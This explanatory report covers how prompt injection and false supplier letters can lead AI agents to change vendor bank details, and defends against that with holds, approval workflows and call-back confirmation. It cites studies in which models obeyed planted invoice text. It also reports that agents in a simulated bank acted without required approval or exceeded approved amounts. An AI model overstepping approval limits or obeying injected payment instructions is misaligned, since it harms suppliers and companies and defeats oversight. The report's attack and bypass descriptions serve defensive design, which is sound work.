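# Out-of-band confirmation and human approval for AI-initiated changes to vendor bank details

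## How manipulated input can change a vendor's bank details

Out-of-band confirmation and human approval are two safeguards against payment diversion, a fraud in which money that a company owes to a supplier goes to a criminal's account instead. Out-of-band confirmation means checking a request through a different channel from the one it arrived by, for instance by writing to a contact already on file. Human approval means that a change takes effect only once an authorised person consents to it. Before today's AI, finance departments already used both against criminals who wrote to clerks in a supplier's name. They now matter to AI security because some companies let language models read invoices and email and update suppliers' bank details, and a manipulated document can lead a model to enter a criminal's account.

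### From invoice to payment

The fraud targets the vendor record, a supplier's entry in a company's accounting system. It typically holds the supplier's name, address, contacts, payment terms and bank account.

A routine payment usually starts when the supplier emails an invoice. A clerk or a piece of software reads the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, and compares them with the original order and with what the company received. A manager approves the expense. On a fixed day, the accounting system sends the bank a batch of payments for the approved invoices that are due, taking each account number from the vendor record. A system built this way doesn't use the account number printed on the invoice when it sends the payment.

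A fraudulent bank-detail change, which replaces the account in a vendor record, does more harm than one false payment. A forged invoice for goods nobody ordered has to pass a comparison with purchase orders, and if it does, it yields one payment. After a bank-detail change, the criminal needs no further forgery. The supplier keeps delivering, and its genuine invoices match genuine orders, so invoice checks find nothing wrong. Managers rightly approve the invoices, and every payment run sends the money to the wrong account.

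Suppose a company pays one supplier $48,000 a month and has an AI agent that handles incoming invoices and can edit vendor records. An invoice that appears to come from the supplier contains an instruction to replace the supplier's bank account with another. The agent makes the change, and at the end of the month $48,000 goes to the new account. The supplier notices the missing payment but assumes the company is paying late, so it waits. If it complains after the second missed payment, $96,000 has gone to the wrong account. The loss is the regular payment multiplied by the number of payments made before somebody notices, so it grows the longer the supplier waits. The company may well still owe the supplier the full $96,000, though who finally bears the loss depends on the contract and its governing law.

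### Payment diversion before AI agents

Criminals used this fraud on people long before AI agents existed. They usually break into a supplier's mailbox, or set up an address that looks like the supplier's, and tell the customer's accounts department that the supplier has changed banks. A clerk who believes the message updates the vendor record. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime, classifies such cases as business email compromise. Its definition now also covers compromised phone numbers and virtual meeting applications.

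The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with reported losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud caused larger losses. Victims reported losses of $2.95 billion in 21,489 complaints in 2023, and $2.77 billion in 21,442 complaints in 2024. The crime is large and persistent, but a fall in losses in 2024 followed by a rise of about a tenth in 2025 does not show that it is growing rapidly.

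The vendor-fraud share of the $3.05 billion is harder to determine, because the FBI's loss tables give business email compromise as a single line. A study by the BBB, the North American consumer organisation, lists at least six types that the FBI recognises. In only one does the fraudster pose as a supplier asking for payment to a different account. In the others, the fraudster poses as a chief executive ordering a transfer, an executive requesting employees' tax forms, a lawyer or estate agent redirecting the proceeds of a house sale, an employee moving a salary to a new account, or an employer or clergyman asking for gift cards. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* adds requests for cryptocurrency wallets. The variants differ greatly in size, and the payroll version averaged only $7,904 per complaint between January 2018 and June 2019, according to IC3's *Business Email Compromise The $26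 Billion Scam*.

Vendor fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 therefore totaled at most $3.05 billion, and may have been well below that. Actual losses could be higher because, as CyberScoop points out, the figures count only submitted complaints and an unknown number of victims never file one. A much larger figure that also circulates, $55.5 billion from IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024), is not comparable to an annual loss. It is a worldwide total for October 2013 to December 2023, and it measures "exposed" loss, which includes money that criminals tried to take but did not get.

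The 2025 report also lists 135 complaints of business email compromise involving AI, with losses of $30.3 million, about one per cent of the category's total. The FBI's discussion of these complaints concerns criminals who clone an executive's voice or use chatbots to write convincing messages. The figures do not measure the size of the problem with AI agents, because the label covers any complaint that refers to AI. It misses victims who never suspected a chatbot, and it does not separate out cases in which the victim's own AI agent made the change.

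Victims sometimes get their money back. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team acted on 3,900 incidents of various kinds of fraud, involving $1.16 billion, and secured freezes on $679 million of it, or 58 per cent. One of its successes involved a city government office in Oregon that had wired more than $6 million to a fraudster in April 2025. Luckily for the city, the receiving account was already frozen because a property buyer in Missouri had sent $1.3 million to it and reported the fraud the month before. The receiving bank queried the new transfer and the sending bank recalled it. The FBI advises victims to contact the bank immediately, but in the $48,000 example nobody does so until the first payment is at least a month old.

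### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for example by reading email and editing records. The model only takes in and produces text. Surrounding software gives it the company's instructions, the task and a list of tools. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, such as to open an attachment or change a vendor record, the software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. This cycle repeats until the task is finished.

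*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. An advisory agent only recommends. A supervised agent executes types of transaction that people have approved in advance, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. A delegated agent acts on its own across a broad range of transactions, and people review its work periodically. A fully autonomous agent has only goals and constraints to follow. The agent in the $48,000 example is a delegated agent for vendor records. Requiring confirmation or approval for bank-detail changes would make it a supervised agent for those changes, without changing how it does the rest of its work.

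Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) uses "indirect" for the case relevant here, in which the user is honest and the text sits in outside content such as a web page, an email or a database field. Models are vulnerable because they receive both the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice as text. Developers train models to give the two different weight, but this learned tendency can fail.

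*A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing AI agents, describes a scenario very close to the $48,000 example. Employees use an AI assistant to extract details from invoices, and the extracted data feed the payment schedule. An attacker hides an instruction in a legitimate-looking invoice, and the assistant replaces the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's. According to the proposal, nobody catches the change because employees cannot reliably check the details of every invoice at scale. The proposal does not measure how often the attack succeeds. The false number in this scenario is part of the data from one invoice, whereas in the $48,000 example it is saved in the vendor record and stays there.

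Restricting who may edit vendor records does not prevent this kind of manipulation, because the agent makes the edit with its own valid credentials and the company has authorised it to do so. An outsider who emails an invoice therefore needs no login. The access check compares the account making the edit with the list of permitted accounts, so it cannot detect that the agent is acting on a stranger's instructions. This is a form of the "confused deputy" problem, already known from older software, in which a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in finance, states that once an injected instruction gets past the input filters, "every downstream tool call becomes a privileged operation". The audit log does not reveal the manipulation either, since it shows an authorised agent performing an authorised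 action.

An agent with read-only access cannot edit vendor records, and *A2AS* recommends such access for invoice processing. Somebody else must then enter each change, however, and that person may simply copy what the agent has extracted. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026), a design for guarding agents that control cryptocurrency wallets, assumes that an attacker can put anything into what the agent reads, so the agent may propose any transaction. It therefore focuses on what the surrounding system guarantees when that happens. For vendor records, the equivalent guarantee would be a hold, enforced by the record system, that keeps the new account from taking effect.

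### How often models obey planted text

The evidence is patchy and does not show that current models almost never obey such text. If it did, most of this risk would be theoretical.

Most of the evidence goes back to AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It puts an agent in four simulated settings (banking, travel, workplace chat and office work) and plants instructions in the material the agent reads. In a typical banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the bill contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. The agent fails if it follows that instruction. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the benchmark's 949 security tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o with no added defence, and it followed the planted instructions in 57.7 per cent of them. That figure covers all four settings, and the model is long out of date.

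In the same experiments, a second model that cleaned the tool outputs before the agent saw them reduced the attacks' success rate to zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who obtained this result, concluded that the existing benchmarks were too easy, with weak attacks and flawed measures of success. *AutoDojo* (2026) makes the same criticism. In its example, the user again asks the agent to pay a bill, and a filter removes all of the standard attack text, leaving only a harmless fragment. The benchmark then tests the filter against attack text reworded to adapt to the defence. Criminals also rewrite their messages, so a low success rate for a fixed, published attack is weak evidence that a defence would stop them.

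*Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defence that shows the model its text as an image, against attacks that people searched for by hand. The paper reports that one of the simplest attacks, an ordinary-looking invoice with an added request, succeeded on an AgentDojo banking task against all four of the models those people targeted, and against three of them when the text was shown as an image. It also worked on banking tasks against Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from earlier that year. More elaborate messages that invoked authority often failed against Opus 4.7 after succeeding against weaker models. The plain invoice transferred better, perhaps because a request to move money seems normal in a bill. Because people were looking for attacks that worked, these results show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

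By contrast, *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) includes a transcript in which an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash opens a bill containing a planted demand for $50, flags it as a possible prompt injection attempt, and asks whether the user has another invoice. The transcript shows a single run, the planted demand was crude, and the paper is about an added defence.

Ghosh's test comes closest to a current model handling money. A model operated a cryptocurrency wallet and proposed transactions in ten tasks, each run once with Claude Opus 5.5 and once with the smaller Claude Haiku, for a total of 20 episodes. Six of the ten tasks contained an injection. Both models ignored a spoofed invoice that gave the attacker's address for payment and a promoted but fake trading venue. Opus also declined two other injections, including an instruction to hand over ownership of a vault, while Haiku reported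 that it tried to follow both and ran into a safety filter in the software around it. Both models were deceived by a documentation page that described a fake "bridge", a service for moving funds between blockchains. Each proposed a deposit that would have gone to the attacker, but a guard outside the model blocked it.

The finding on invoices rests on only two runs, one for each model. If each model obeyed such invoices half the time, both runs would still come out clean one time in four. Ghosh had also told the agents, truthfully, that they were working on a research testbed, which may have made them more careful than they would be in real use. In a separate experiment in the same paper, Claude Opus 5.5 instead reviewed scripted transactions, and it stopped only three of five payments in which the money for an invoice went to the attacker instead of the payee.

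None of this gives a success rate for the $48,000 example, in which an agent with write access to vendor records reads a supplier's invoice. The evidence suggests that capable models now resist many crude injections but that some plain ones still succeed, and an attacker can send as many invoices as he likes. If one in a hundred succeeds, a company that receives a few hundred malicious invoices should expect to lose money.

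### Three causes of a wrong change

A wrong account number can enter a vendor record because the agent followed an injected instruction, acted on a false but ordinary request, or made a mistake of its own. These causes need different remedies, but the resulting edit may look the same in all three cases, with a new account number entered by an authorised agent.

An injected instruction is a command to the agent, placed in a document that should not contain one. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a banking example in which the user asks for a transfer to savings, but planted text makes the agent abandon that task and pay a bill instead. Because the command does not belong in the document, a filter or a well-trained model can detect it, at least in principle.

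A false but ordinary request contains no such command. Suppose the $48,000 supplier appears to write that it has moved to a new bank and would like future payments sent there. Real suppliers announce bank changes in much the same words. An agent that updates the record is doing what the company would want if the letter were true, and a clerk might do the same. The same survey describes a similar case, in which the agent picks the right tool and recipient but accepts a false "correction" in the data and sends the wrong amount. Jia and colleagues use a case that involves no technical trick and in which no single step looks alarming enough to stop. A borrower submits a 20-million-yuan invoice for "technical consulting services", explains that its business has changed, and cites its standing as a listed company.

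*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) specifies a test that uses pairs of emails, one genuine and one an attack, in categories that include invoice follow-ups and supplier correspondence. The two emails must match in tone and structure and differ in length by no more than 15 words, and the attack must be good enough to fool a careful human reader. If the emails meet that standard, closer reading will not help a model or a person much. To find out whether a supplier has really changed banks, the company needs to ask the supplier, for instance by calling a telephone number it already had.

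An agent can also enter the wrong bank details without any attacker involved. It might misread a digit in a scanned letter, or enter one supplier's genuine new account in the record of another with a similar name. In Ghosh's wallet tests, Haiku twice proposed a malformed transaction, once in a task with no injection. Those transactions would have failed anyway. A misread account number may fail too, since many account formats include check digits that catch such errors. Entering a genuine account in the wrong record is worse, because the number is valid and the account is open, so the bank has no formatting error to reject. Calling the company that sent the letter would not expose the mistake either, because that company did change banks and would confirm it.

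## Holding the change outside the AI system

Because a model may fail to recognise a false bank-detail change, a company can put the protection in the accounting software that stores its vendor records. There it can place the change on hold, so that no payment can go to the new account until somebody has met a set condition. The condition might be a telephone call to the supplier, an administrator's approval, or both. The new account number may already be in the database during the hold.

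The record system has to enforce this state, whatever the agent does. Several arrangements that resemble a hold fail that test.

### Instructions, alerts and voluntary escalation

A company can instruct its agent to get approval before changing bank details, but the agent can still make the change without approval, so the control depends on its compliance. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) measured that compliance with no attacker present. Four models (Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol) assisted a simulated bank manager and had to obtain approval through a review queue before certain financial actions. On nine tasks that Rupawalla audited, the agents carried out the action in 255 attempts and broke the approval rule in 41 of them (16 per cent). They acted without prior approval 31 times, exceeded the approved amount five times, and paid $20.47 too little five times. In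 one attempt, Gemini had authority to transfer only $43,650, read that its revised request was still pending, and transferred $51,800 anyway.

Grok broke the rule in none of its 67 attempts, while Gemini broke it in 17 of 64. A company that relies on an instruction therefore depends on how one model behaves, which may change with the next version. The simulated bank's software also accepted the unapproved payments, which a hold would have blocked.

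An alert notifies someone of a change but doesn't stop it. According to Oracle's *Redwood*, its supplier software sends "FYI" notices after someone approves, rejects or cancels a change to a supplier's profile. If a company relied on such a notice alone, someone would have to read it, see the problem and reverse the edit before the next payment run. In the $48,000 example, that person could have nearly a month or less than an hour, depending on when the invoice arrived.

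Some designs suspend the action but let the agent decide when. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes that an autonomous agent compare each planned action with the company's rules, then choose to proceed, correct itself or escalate to a person. In one scenario, a procurement agent plans to place a $45,000 order, recognises that this exceeds a $10,000 limit, and waits for a manager. The manager sees the order only because the agent reasoned correctly. A deceived agent might decide that a new account number merely corrects a typing error and needs no escalation. Ordinary software can compare two amounts and detect an edit to an account-number field, so a company has no reason to leave either check to the model.

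*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling companies' agents, separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to let it go ahead. The operation continues if it is approved and ends if it is rejected. If nobody answers in time, the system ends the operation or keeps holding it, depending on the company's configuration. An unanswered bank-detail change must never go ahead, or an attacker could get one through while the approver is on holiday.

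### Why a hold can work when the agent is deceived

The argument for a hold has three premises:

1. A bank-detail change cannot affect payments until somebody releases it.
2. The agent cannot release it.
3. The agent has no other route by which it could send the supplier's money to a new account.

If all three are true, the agent cannot redirect payments on its own, even if an attacker has completely deceived it. This argument doesn't depend on how often models obey planted text. It also covers false but ordinary requests and the agent's own mistakes, because the hold applies to the edit regardless of its cause. It doesn't establish that the person releasing the change will make the right decision, since the hold only gives that person time to check, and they may check poorly.

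Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways of building agents that meet this standard to some degree. One is to fix the list of actions before the agent reads anything from outside. In their example, a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to his boss. Text planted in the calendar cannot add another action, but it can still change what the email says.

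Such a design would help an agent that only records invoices, because changing a bank account would not be on its list of allowed actions. It would help much less if the agent's job were to process suppliers' letters about new accounts, because that change would be on the list and the attacker would supply the account number.

A company can also prevent the agent from changing bank details. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, outlines an invoice agent that compares invoices with supplier records, purchase orders and goods receipts, and drafts a note about any mismatch, but cannot change supplier records. A deceived clerk can still enter a false change, so a hold on every user's edits is worth having even if the agent has no write access.

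### SAP stores the change and blocks payment

SAP, which makes accounting software for large businesses, calls its version dual control. The company using it marks certain fields in the vendor record as sensitive. When a clerk edits one of them, the new value takes effect in the record immediately, but SAP blocks the vendor from the payment run until a second authorised person reviews and confirms the edit. The person who made the edit cannot confirm it. If nobody confirms it, the vendor remains blocked and the new value stays in the record.

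According to an SAP support article, the block applies to the automatic payment run and to cheque printing but not to ordinary manual payments, because it is meant to prevent inadvertent payments. Suppose the $48,000 supplier complains that its money is late, and a clerk pays the invoice by hand. The record already contains the unconfirmed account, so the payment may go to the criminal while the hold is still in force. An agent with permission to enter manual payments could do the same. The first premise is then false, even though the screen shows the supplier as blocked.

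Business Central, Microsoft's accounting product for smaller companies, uses a different design from SAP's. Microsoft's *Request approval of a record* describes a restriction that stops users from posting an unapproved record, exporting it as a payment or printing it as a cheque.

The choice of sensitive fields also matters. SAP's *automatic payment blocking when changing the bank details of the business partner* (2023) lists the bank's identifying key, its country, the account number and the IBAN (the international account number) as separate fields. If a company protected only the domestic account number, someone could change the IBAN without triggering a block.

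SAP's documentation is also unclear about what happens when the second person rejects an edit. In SAP's general description, the block lasts until somebody confirms the edit, but for the cloud edition, SAP states that the block ends when the second person "confirms or rejects" the edit. If a rejection lifted the block without restoring the old account number, the next payment run would pay the account that the reviewer had rejected. A company should reject a trial edit in a test system and see which number remains.

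### Dynamics 365 and Oracle keep the change as a proposal

Microsoft's Dynamics 365 Finance holds an edit to a protected bank account field as a proposed change, according to Microsoft's *Vendor bank account workflow*. The user submits the change, an approver compares the current and proposed values, and the system updates the record only after approval. A newly added bank account also can't be used until it is approved. Any user can cancel a request in progress, which returns it to its unsubmitted state without putting the change into effect.

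The protection depends on three separate settings, which cover new bank accounts, edits made on screen and updates to existing accounts by data import. For imports, the company chooses whether the system accepts changes without approval, refuses changes to protected fields, or turns them into proposals. If a company switches on the first two protections but leaves imports unchecked, bulk files can still change existing accounts without approval.

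Oracle's software also sends bank-detail changes to an approver once a company has enabled the feature. Oracle's *Internal Supplier Profile Bank Account Change* lists the edits that need approval, which include creating an account, updating one, making one the primary account, and designating one for a factor, a firm that buys a supplier's unpaid invoices and collects the money. Clicking "Save" stores the edit without submitting it, and clicking "Submit" sends it for approval. Oracle supplies no approval rules by default, so the company must write at least one.

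An AI agent's changes could bypass the approval hold. According to Oracle's *How You Configure Internal Changes on Supplier Profile Approvals*, creating or updating suppliers through imports or REST services "won't raise change requests". REST services are interfaces through which other programs read and edit records, and an agent's tools are likely to use one. A company has to test the hold through the agent's own connection, because a clerk's on-screen edit could wait for approval while the agent's edits take effect immediately.

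### Freezing payment or paying the old account

Record systems also differ in what they block during the hold. SAP freezes automatic payments to the supplier. FISPAN, whose payment software connects to accounting systems such as NetSuite, blocks all payments to a supplier while a change to its bank details is pending, according to its *Entity Bank Details Approvals*. Sage Intacct, another accounting system, also restricts invoices. Its *About vendor approvals* says that users cannot enter new invoices for the supplier, except as drafts, or select existing ones for payment until somebody approves the edited record.

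Dynamics 365 leaves the old value in the record during the hold, so a payment run in that period should use the old account. But *Vendor Workflows* (2024), a practitioner's walk-through, describes an edited bank account as "ready to be used again" after approval, which could mean that payments stop until then. A trial payment would show which happens in a particular installation.

If the request in the $48,000 example is false and the hold lasts through the monthly payment run, the attacker gets nothing whether the system pays the old account or freezes payment. But the real supplier gets its $48,000 on time only if the system pays the old account. Freezing payment lets anyone who can get a false request into the queue delay a supplier's money, and the supplier's complaints put pressure on the approver to release the change quickly.

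If the request is genuine, the old account may still be open, in which case the supplier receives its money there. If the supplier has closed it, the bank will normally return the payment and the company will have to send it again. Freezing the payment avoids the return and resend but also makes the payment late.

Paying the old account is therefore the better default. It is also safer if a payment gets past the hold, because the money goes to an account the company has used before, whereas in SAP's design it can go to the unconfirmed account. Freezing payments makes sense when the old account is in doubt, such as when the supplier reports that a criminal controls it or the company suspects that an earlier change was false.

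### Keeping the agent away from the release

The second premise fails if the agent is allowed to approve its own edit. SAP prevents self-approval automatically, but in Dynamics 365 the company has to turn this protection on. Microsoft's *Set up bank accounts and bank account approvals for vendors* instructs administrators to enable "Disallow approval by submitter", which applies to every workflow in the system.

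These rules compare user accounts, however, and an account used by an AI agent may not represent a separate person. An agent using an administrator's login has the administrator's approval rights. If a company uses one agent to enter changes and another to approve them, the software registers two users, but both agents may have read the same false letter. The agent needs its own account without approval rights, and it must not have access to any mailbox or link that an approver could use to give consent.

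Permission to change the settings is just as important as permission to release a hold, because an agent that can switch off the hold doesn't need to release it. Administrators easily accumulate such permissions. For example, Sage Intacct requires the administrator who enables vendor approval to have approval permissions, and recommends removing them afterwards if the administrator no longer needs them.

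### Routes that bypass the hold

The third premise is the hardest to satisfy. A hold on the account number in an existing vendor record leaves several other ways to divert the supplier's money.

Without changing the supplier's original record, the agent could create a second one containing the criminal's account and book the supplier's genuine invoices there. *Vendor Workflows* notes that Dynamics 365 does not require approval to create a vendor, but a company can require approval for every new bank account, including a new vendor's. Sage Intacct sends both new and edited vendor records to an approver. A company should hold the first bank account of every new vendor and have an approver check whether the supplier already has a record under a slightly different name.

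The agent may not need a new vendor record. Many accounting systems let users enter a payee's bank details directly on an invoice, for suppliers they expect to pay only once. In Dynamics 365, a user can also edit a payment line to select another of the supplier's bank accounts. That is less dangerous if every account on the list has been approved, but the list may still include an old account that the supplier no longer controls. SAP lets companies treat "alternative payee", which names another party to receive the supplier's money, as a sensitive field.

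Bulk import is a common gap because companies load thousands of records and do not want to approve each one. SAP requires somebody to confirm migrated records as if they were edits, but for security reasons it offers no mass confirmation. It therefore suggests that companies consider switching dual control off before a data migration and on again afterwards. While dual control is off, nothing holds a false account number for confirmation. Oracle's bank-account import still works while another change to the same supplier's bank details awaits approval.

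Synchronisation between systems creates a similar problem. According to FISPAN's *Vendor Approvals (BC365)*, approvers cannot reject changes that arrive from the company's main accounting system, because a rejection might conflict with the data there. If a deceived agent edits the main system in that arrangement, the record changes before the approver sees it.

An attacker can also change the vendor's contact details before trying to change the bank account. Suppose the attacker sends a letter in March giving a new telephone number for the $48,000 supplier, and the agent updates the vendor record. In May the attacker sends another letter announcing a new bank account. As designed, the record system holds the change and an employee calls the number in the vendor record to check it. That number came from the March letter, so the attacker answers and confirms the change.

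Changes to telephone numbers, email addresses and contact names therefore need a hold as well. This may take extra configuration. Oracle's software lets companies choose which parts of a supplier's profile need approval, and changes to the other parts take effect immediately. Oracle appears to have dealt with the problem in its own purchasing. Its *banking detail process faq*, written for its suppliers, explains that a bank change waits until a designated "Trusted Party" has confirmed it, and that the supplier must submit an amended form to change that party.

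A company can find many of these gaps by logging in with the agent's permissions and trying to redirect a test supplier's payment by each route.

### Experimental evidence for enforcement outside the model

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared defences that try to make a model resist planted instructions with defences that check its actions from outside. They built 13 tasks and 12 tools for actions such as sending email, writing files and changing industrial settings. The agents were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, two open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Each model went through 156 attack episodes per defence. In each episode, the model read material containing a planted instruction and proposed actions, which passed through the defence being tested.

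The strongest external defence was a monitor, a rule-based program that allowed only the particular actions the user's task required. With it in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64 per cent of episodes and the larger model in 84 per cent, but the monitor allowed that action in only 1.3 per cent (2 episodes) and 7.7 per cent (12 episodes) respectively. With no defence, the attacker succeeded in 66 per cent of episodes with the smaller model and 86 per cent with the larger. A simpler monitor, which checked only whether the agent was using a permitted tool, allowed the attacker's action in 42 and 67 per cent of episodes. For vendor records, the equivalent of that weak rule would be "this agent may edit suppliers".

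All 14 attacks that passed the strongest monitor came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a status report and the attack made it write a false one. The monitor could check that the agent was writing the right file, but not whether the content was true. A bank-detail change presents the same difficulty, because a rule can hold every new account number but cannot establish whose account it is. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* acknowledges this limit for legitimate values that come from untrusted data.

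When there was no attack, the larger model completed 99 per cent of its tasks both with the monitor and with no defence. The smaller model completed more tasks with the monitor, 71 per cent compared with 50 per cent with no defence, because the monitor blocked unauthorised actions that the model took by mistake.

The low admission rates were partly built in because, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge, they wrote the monitor's permissions to match the list they used to judge which actions were authorised. A real company has to work out the permissions itself and may miss one of the routes described above. The models tested were also small and far behind current ones, and none of the tasks involved vendor records. On the larger model, marking outside text as untrusted and asking the model to detect attacks did better than the monitor, reducing successful attacks to zero. On the smaller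 model, the same combination let 10 per cent through. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so neither figure is much evidence of how the combination would perform against attackers who adapt.

Aljumaily and colleagues studied human approval only in simulation, without human reviewers. They assumed a reviewer who starts out catching 90 per cent of harmful requests, becomes less reliable as legitimate requests accumulate, and loses another 7 per cent of the remaining accuracy for each earlier attempt or request in an attack. With human review but no monitor, a fully compromised agent that kept trying eventually got a severe action approved in every episode. When they removed the assumed decline in accuracy, the agent still succeeded in 92.6 per cent of episodes.

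A reviewer who catches nine in ten harmful requests gives little protection against somebody who can keep asking. If each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* harmful requests gets through is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65 per cent after ten requests and 93 per cent after 25.

The simulated system limited severe actions by automatically denying further requests once an episode reached a cap. A severe action got through in 17 per cent of episodes with a cap of one, 37 per cent with two, 73 per cent with four and 98 per cent with eight. The cap of one also reduced the completion of legitimate tasks from 99.5 to 95.4 per cent. When the strongest monitor screened requests before the reviewer saw them, no severe action got through, with or without a cap.

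These percentages depend on the assumed reviewer and should not serve as estimates for a real finance department. Actual approvers might become suspicious after a second odd request, or might approve everything from the start. One of the simulation's assumptions, that models would obey stronger attacks more often, did not hold when Aljumaily and colleagues measured the smaller Qwen model. But arithmetic alone supports the narrower conclusion that repeated chances make an imperfect check less effective unless something limits them.

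For bank-detail changes, the cap should count requests per supplier, not per session, since an attacker can send another invoice the next day. Oracle's screens already block a further bank-account change while one is pending, but this does not limit the number of successive requests. After a rejection, the record system could refuse new bank-detail changes for that supplier until an employee has spoken to the supplier. An attacker could misuse this lock to delay a genuine change, but if the system keeps paying the old account in the meantime, the supplier will usually still get its money.

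## Confirming the change through a separate channel

A hold keeps a new account number from taking effect, but to find out whose account it is, the company has to ask the supplier. Out-of-band confirmation means checking a request through a different channel from the one it arrived on. If the letter in the $48,000 example came by email, an employee might phone the supplier on a number the company already had and ask whether it has changed banks. This check is known as a call-back.

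Asking the supplier can expose an injected instruction, a false letter or a mistake by the agent, provided the company uses the contact listed in the record that the agent edited. If the agent entered one supplier's genuine account in another supplier's record, the supplier that sent the letter would confirm that it had requested a change, but the supplier whose record changed would know nothing about it.

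### Replies, login codes and notices

A reply in the same email thread is not out-of-band confirmation, because it goes to whoever sent the request, and a fraudster can confirm his own request. In *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape*, Khilnani, who leads fraud education at the US bank Wells Fargo, tells companies to call a known contact on the number in their own system instead of hitting "reply".

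A second login factor, such as a code on a clerk's phone, helps show that the person logging in is really the clerk, but not that the new bank details are genuine. In most payment diversion, the real clerk logs in and enters the wrong account because he believes a false letter.

A notice tells the supplier about a change but lets it stand if nobody replies, whereas out-of-band confirmation keeps the hold in place until the supplier confirms. In 2021, criminals diverted payments meant for two suppliers of the Port of Seattle, which runs the city's seaport and main airport. The Port's internal auditors recommended notices in *ACH Payment Fraud* (2022), but managers objected that these would work only if suppliers read their email and replied.

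Portland, Oregon, benefited from that rule in February 2025, when someone posing as an employee of a contractor on the city's water filtration plant asked the city to change the contractor's bank account and enclosed a letter that appeared to come from a bank. According to ENR's *How Portland, Ore., Recovered a Stolen $6.7M Payment Meant for MWH-Kiewit*, staff emailed a security challenge to the address on file. Nobody answered, so the city did not change the account. The fraudster later got in through the city's supplier portal instead.

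Notices are still worth sending because they can help detect fraud sooner. The Port of Seattle learned of both frauds from the suppliers, about 60 days after the first false payments.

### Two checks called email verification

Software companies and finance departments use the term "email verification" for two checks that protect against different risks. In one, the supplier's contact on file receives an email asking whether the supplier requested the new account. In the other, the paying company's own account owner receives a code by email and enters it to confirm the change.

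Circle, which issues the dollar-pegged cryptocurrency USDC, offers wallets for AI agents. The owner of a wallet can set a spending policy that limits how much the agent may transfer and to whom. When somebody sets a policy, Circle emails a one-time code to confirm it. Payment recipients play no part in this check.

If a company protected its vendor records with such a code, an agent that couldn't read the owner's mailbox couldn't change a bank account on its own. The code wouldn't stop a convincing false letter, though, because an owner who believed that the $48,000 supplier had changed banks would enter the code, and the money would go to the criminal. Only the message to the supplier reaches someone who knows that the letter is false.

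A buyer of accounting software should ask who receives the confirmation email. For bank-detail changes, the message to the supplier matters more, since the account owner usually knows no more about the supplier's bank than the clerk does. A code can also be useful if the company wants proof that one of its own administrators consented.

### Three conditions

Out-of-band confirmation has to meet three conditions:

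1. The attacker does not control the channel.
2. The address or telephone number predates the request.
3. The AI agent cannot answer in place of the person.

If one of them fails, a false change can be confirmed. That may be worse than getting no answer, because an approver who sees a confirmation has a reason to release the hold.

### When the attacker controls the channel

Fraudsters who write in a supplier's name either spoof the sender or hijack the supplier's mailbox. A spoofed email may carry a forged sender address or come from a domain with one letter changed. An attacker who only spoofs the sender cannot read the supplier's mail, so a fresh message to the contact on file reaches the supplier, and the fraud fails.

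An attacker who has hijacked a mailbox can read and answer whatever arrives in it. Microsoft describes attackers doing this in a campaign against energy companies. After breaking into a mailbox, they created a rule that deleted incoming mail and marked it as read, then sent more than 600 phishing emails, many to people the owner had recently corresponded with. Some recipients wrote back to question whether the message was genuine. The attackers read and answered these questions, possibly to say that the message was legitimate, and deleted the exchange. They were after logins, not bank accounts, but a question about a bank account would also have reached them.

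In both Port of Seattle frauds, the criminals wrote from the hijacked mailbox of a real employee at the supplier and copied in supposed colleagues at lookalike domains. One domain read "SeattlePraksFoundation", and the other replaced the lower-case "l" in "UrbanLeague" with a capital "I", which looks the same in many fonts. Seven Port employees missed the misspelling in the first fraud. In the second, an employee wrote to the hijacked mailbox the next day to confirm that the new bank details were in place. The Port sent eight payments totalling about $573,000 to false accounts, but the bank returned one.

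The Port of Seattle's policy required a telephone call for any change requested by email, and nobody made one correctly. The Port's auditors called the telephone check the primary control that failed, and concluded that the supplier would have told the caller its bank had not changed. That seems right, because an attacker who has broken into a mailbox can't answer the supplier's telephone unless he attacks that separately.

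The attacker may also control a mailbox at the paying company. Portland had lost about $1.4 million in an earlier fraud, in April 2022. According to a City of Portland press release (2022), an outsider gained access to an email account at the city's housing bureau and diverted a payment meant for Central City Concern, a nonprofit building affordable housing. The city discovered the theft only after a second attempt on May 17.

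Emails obtained by Ellis for *Before Portland lost $1.4 million in cyber breach* (2022) show that the city treasurer suspected fraud before the money left. She noticed that the name on the receiving account didn't match the nonprofit's, and wanted to be certain that the bureau's finance team had spoken to somebody they knew there. Two officials told her that the bank details were correct, and she released the transfer. That day, a bureau official had been in contact with someone who claimed to be the nonprofit's treasury manager and whose email had its logo at the bottom. According to a city spokeswoman, staff believed they had a confirmation, but it came from the impostor.

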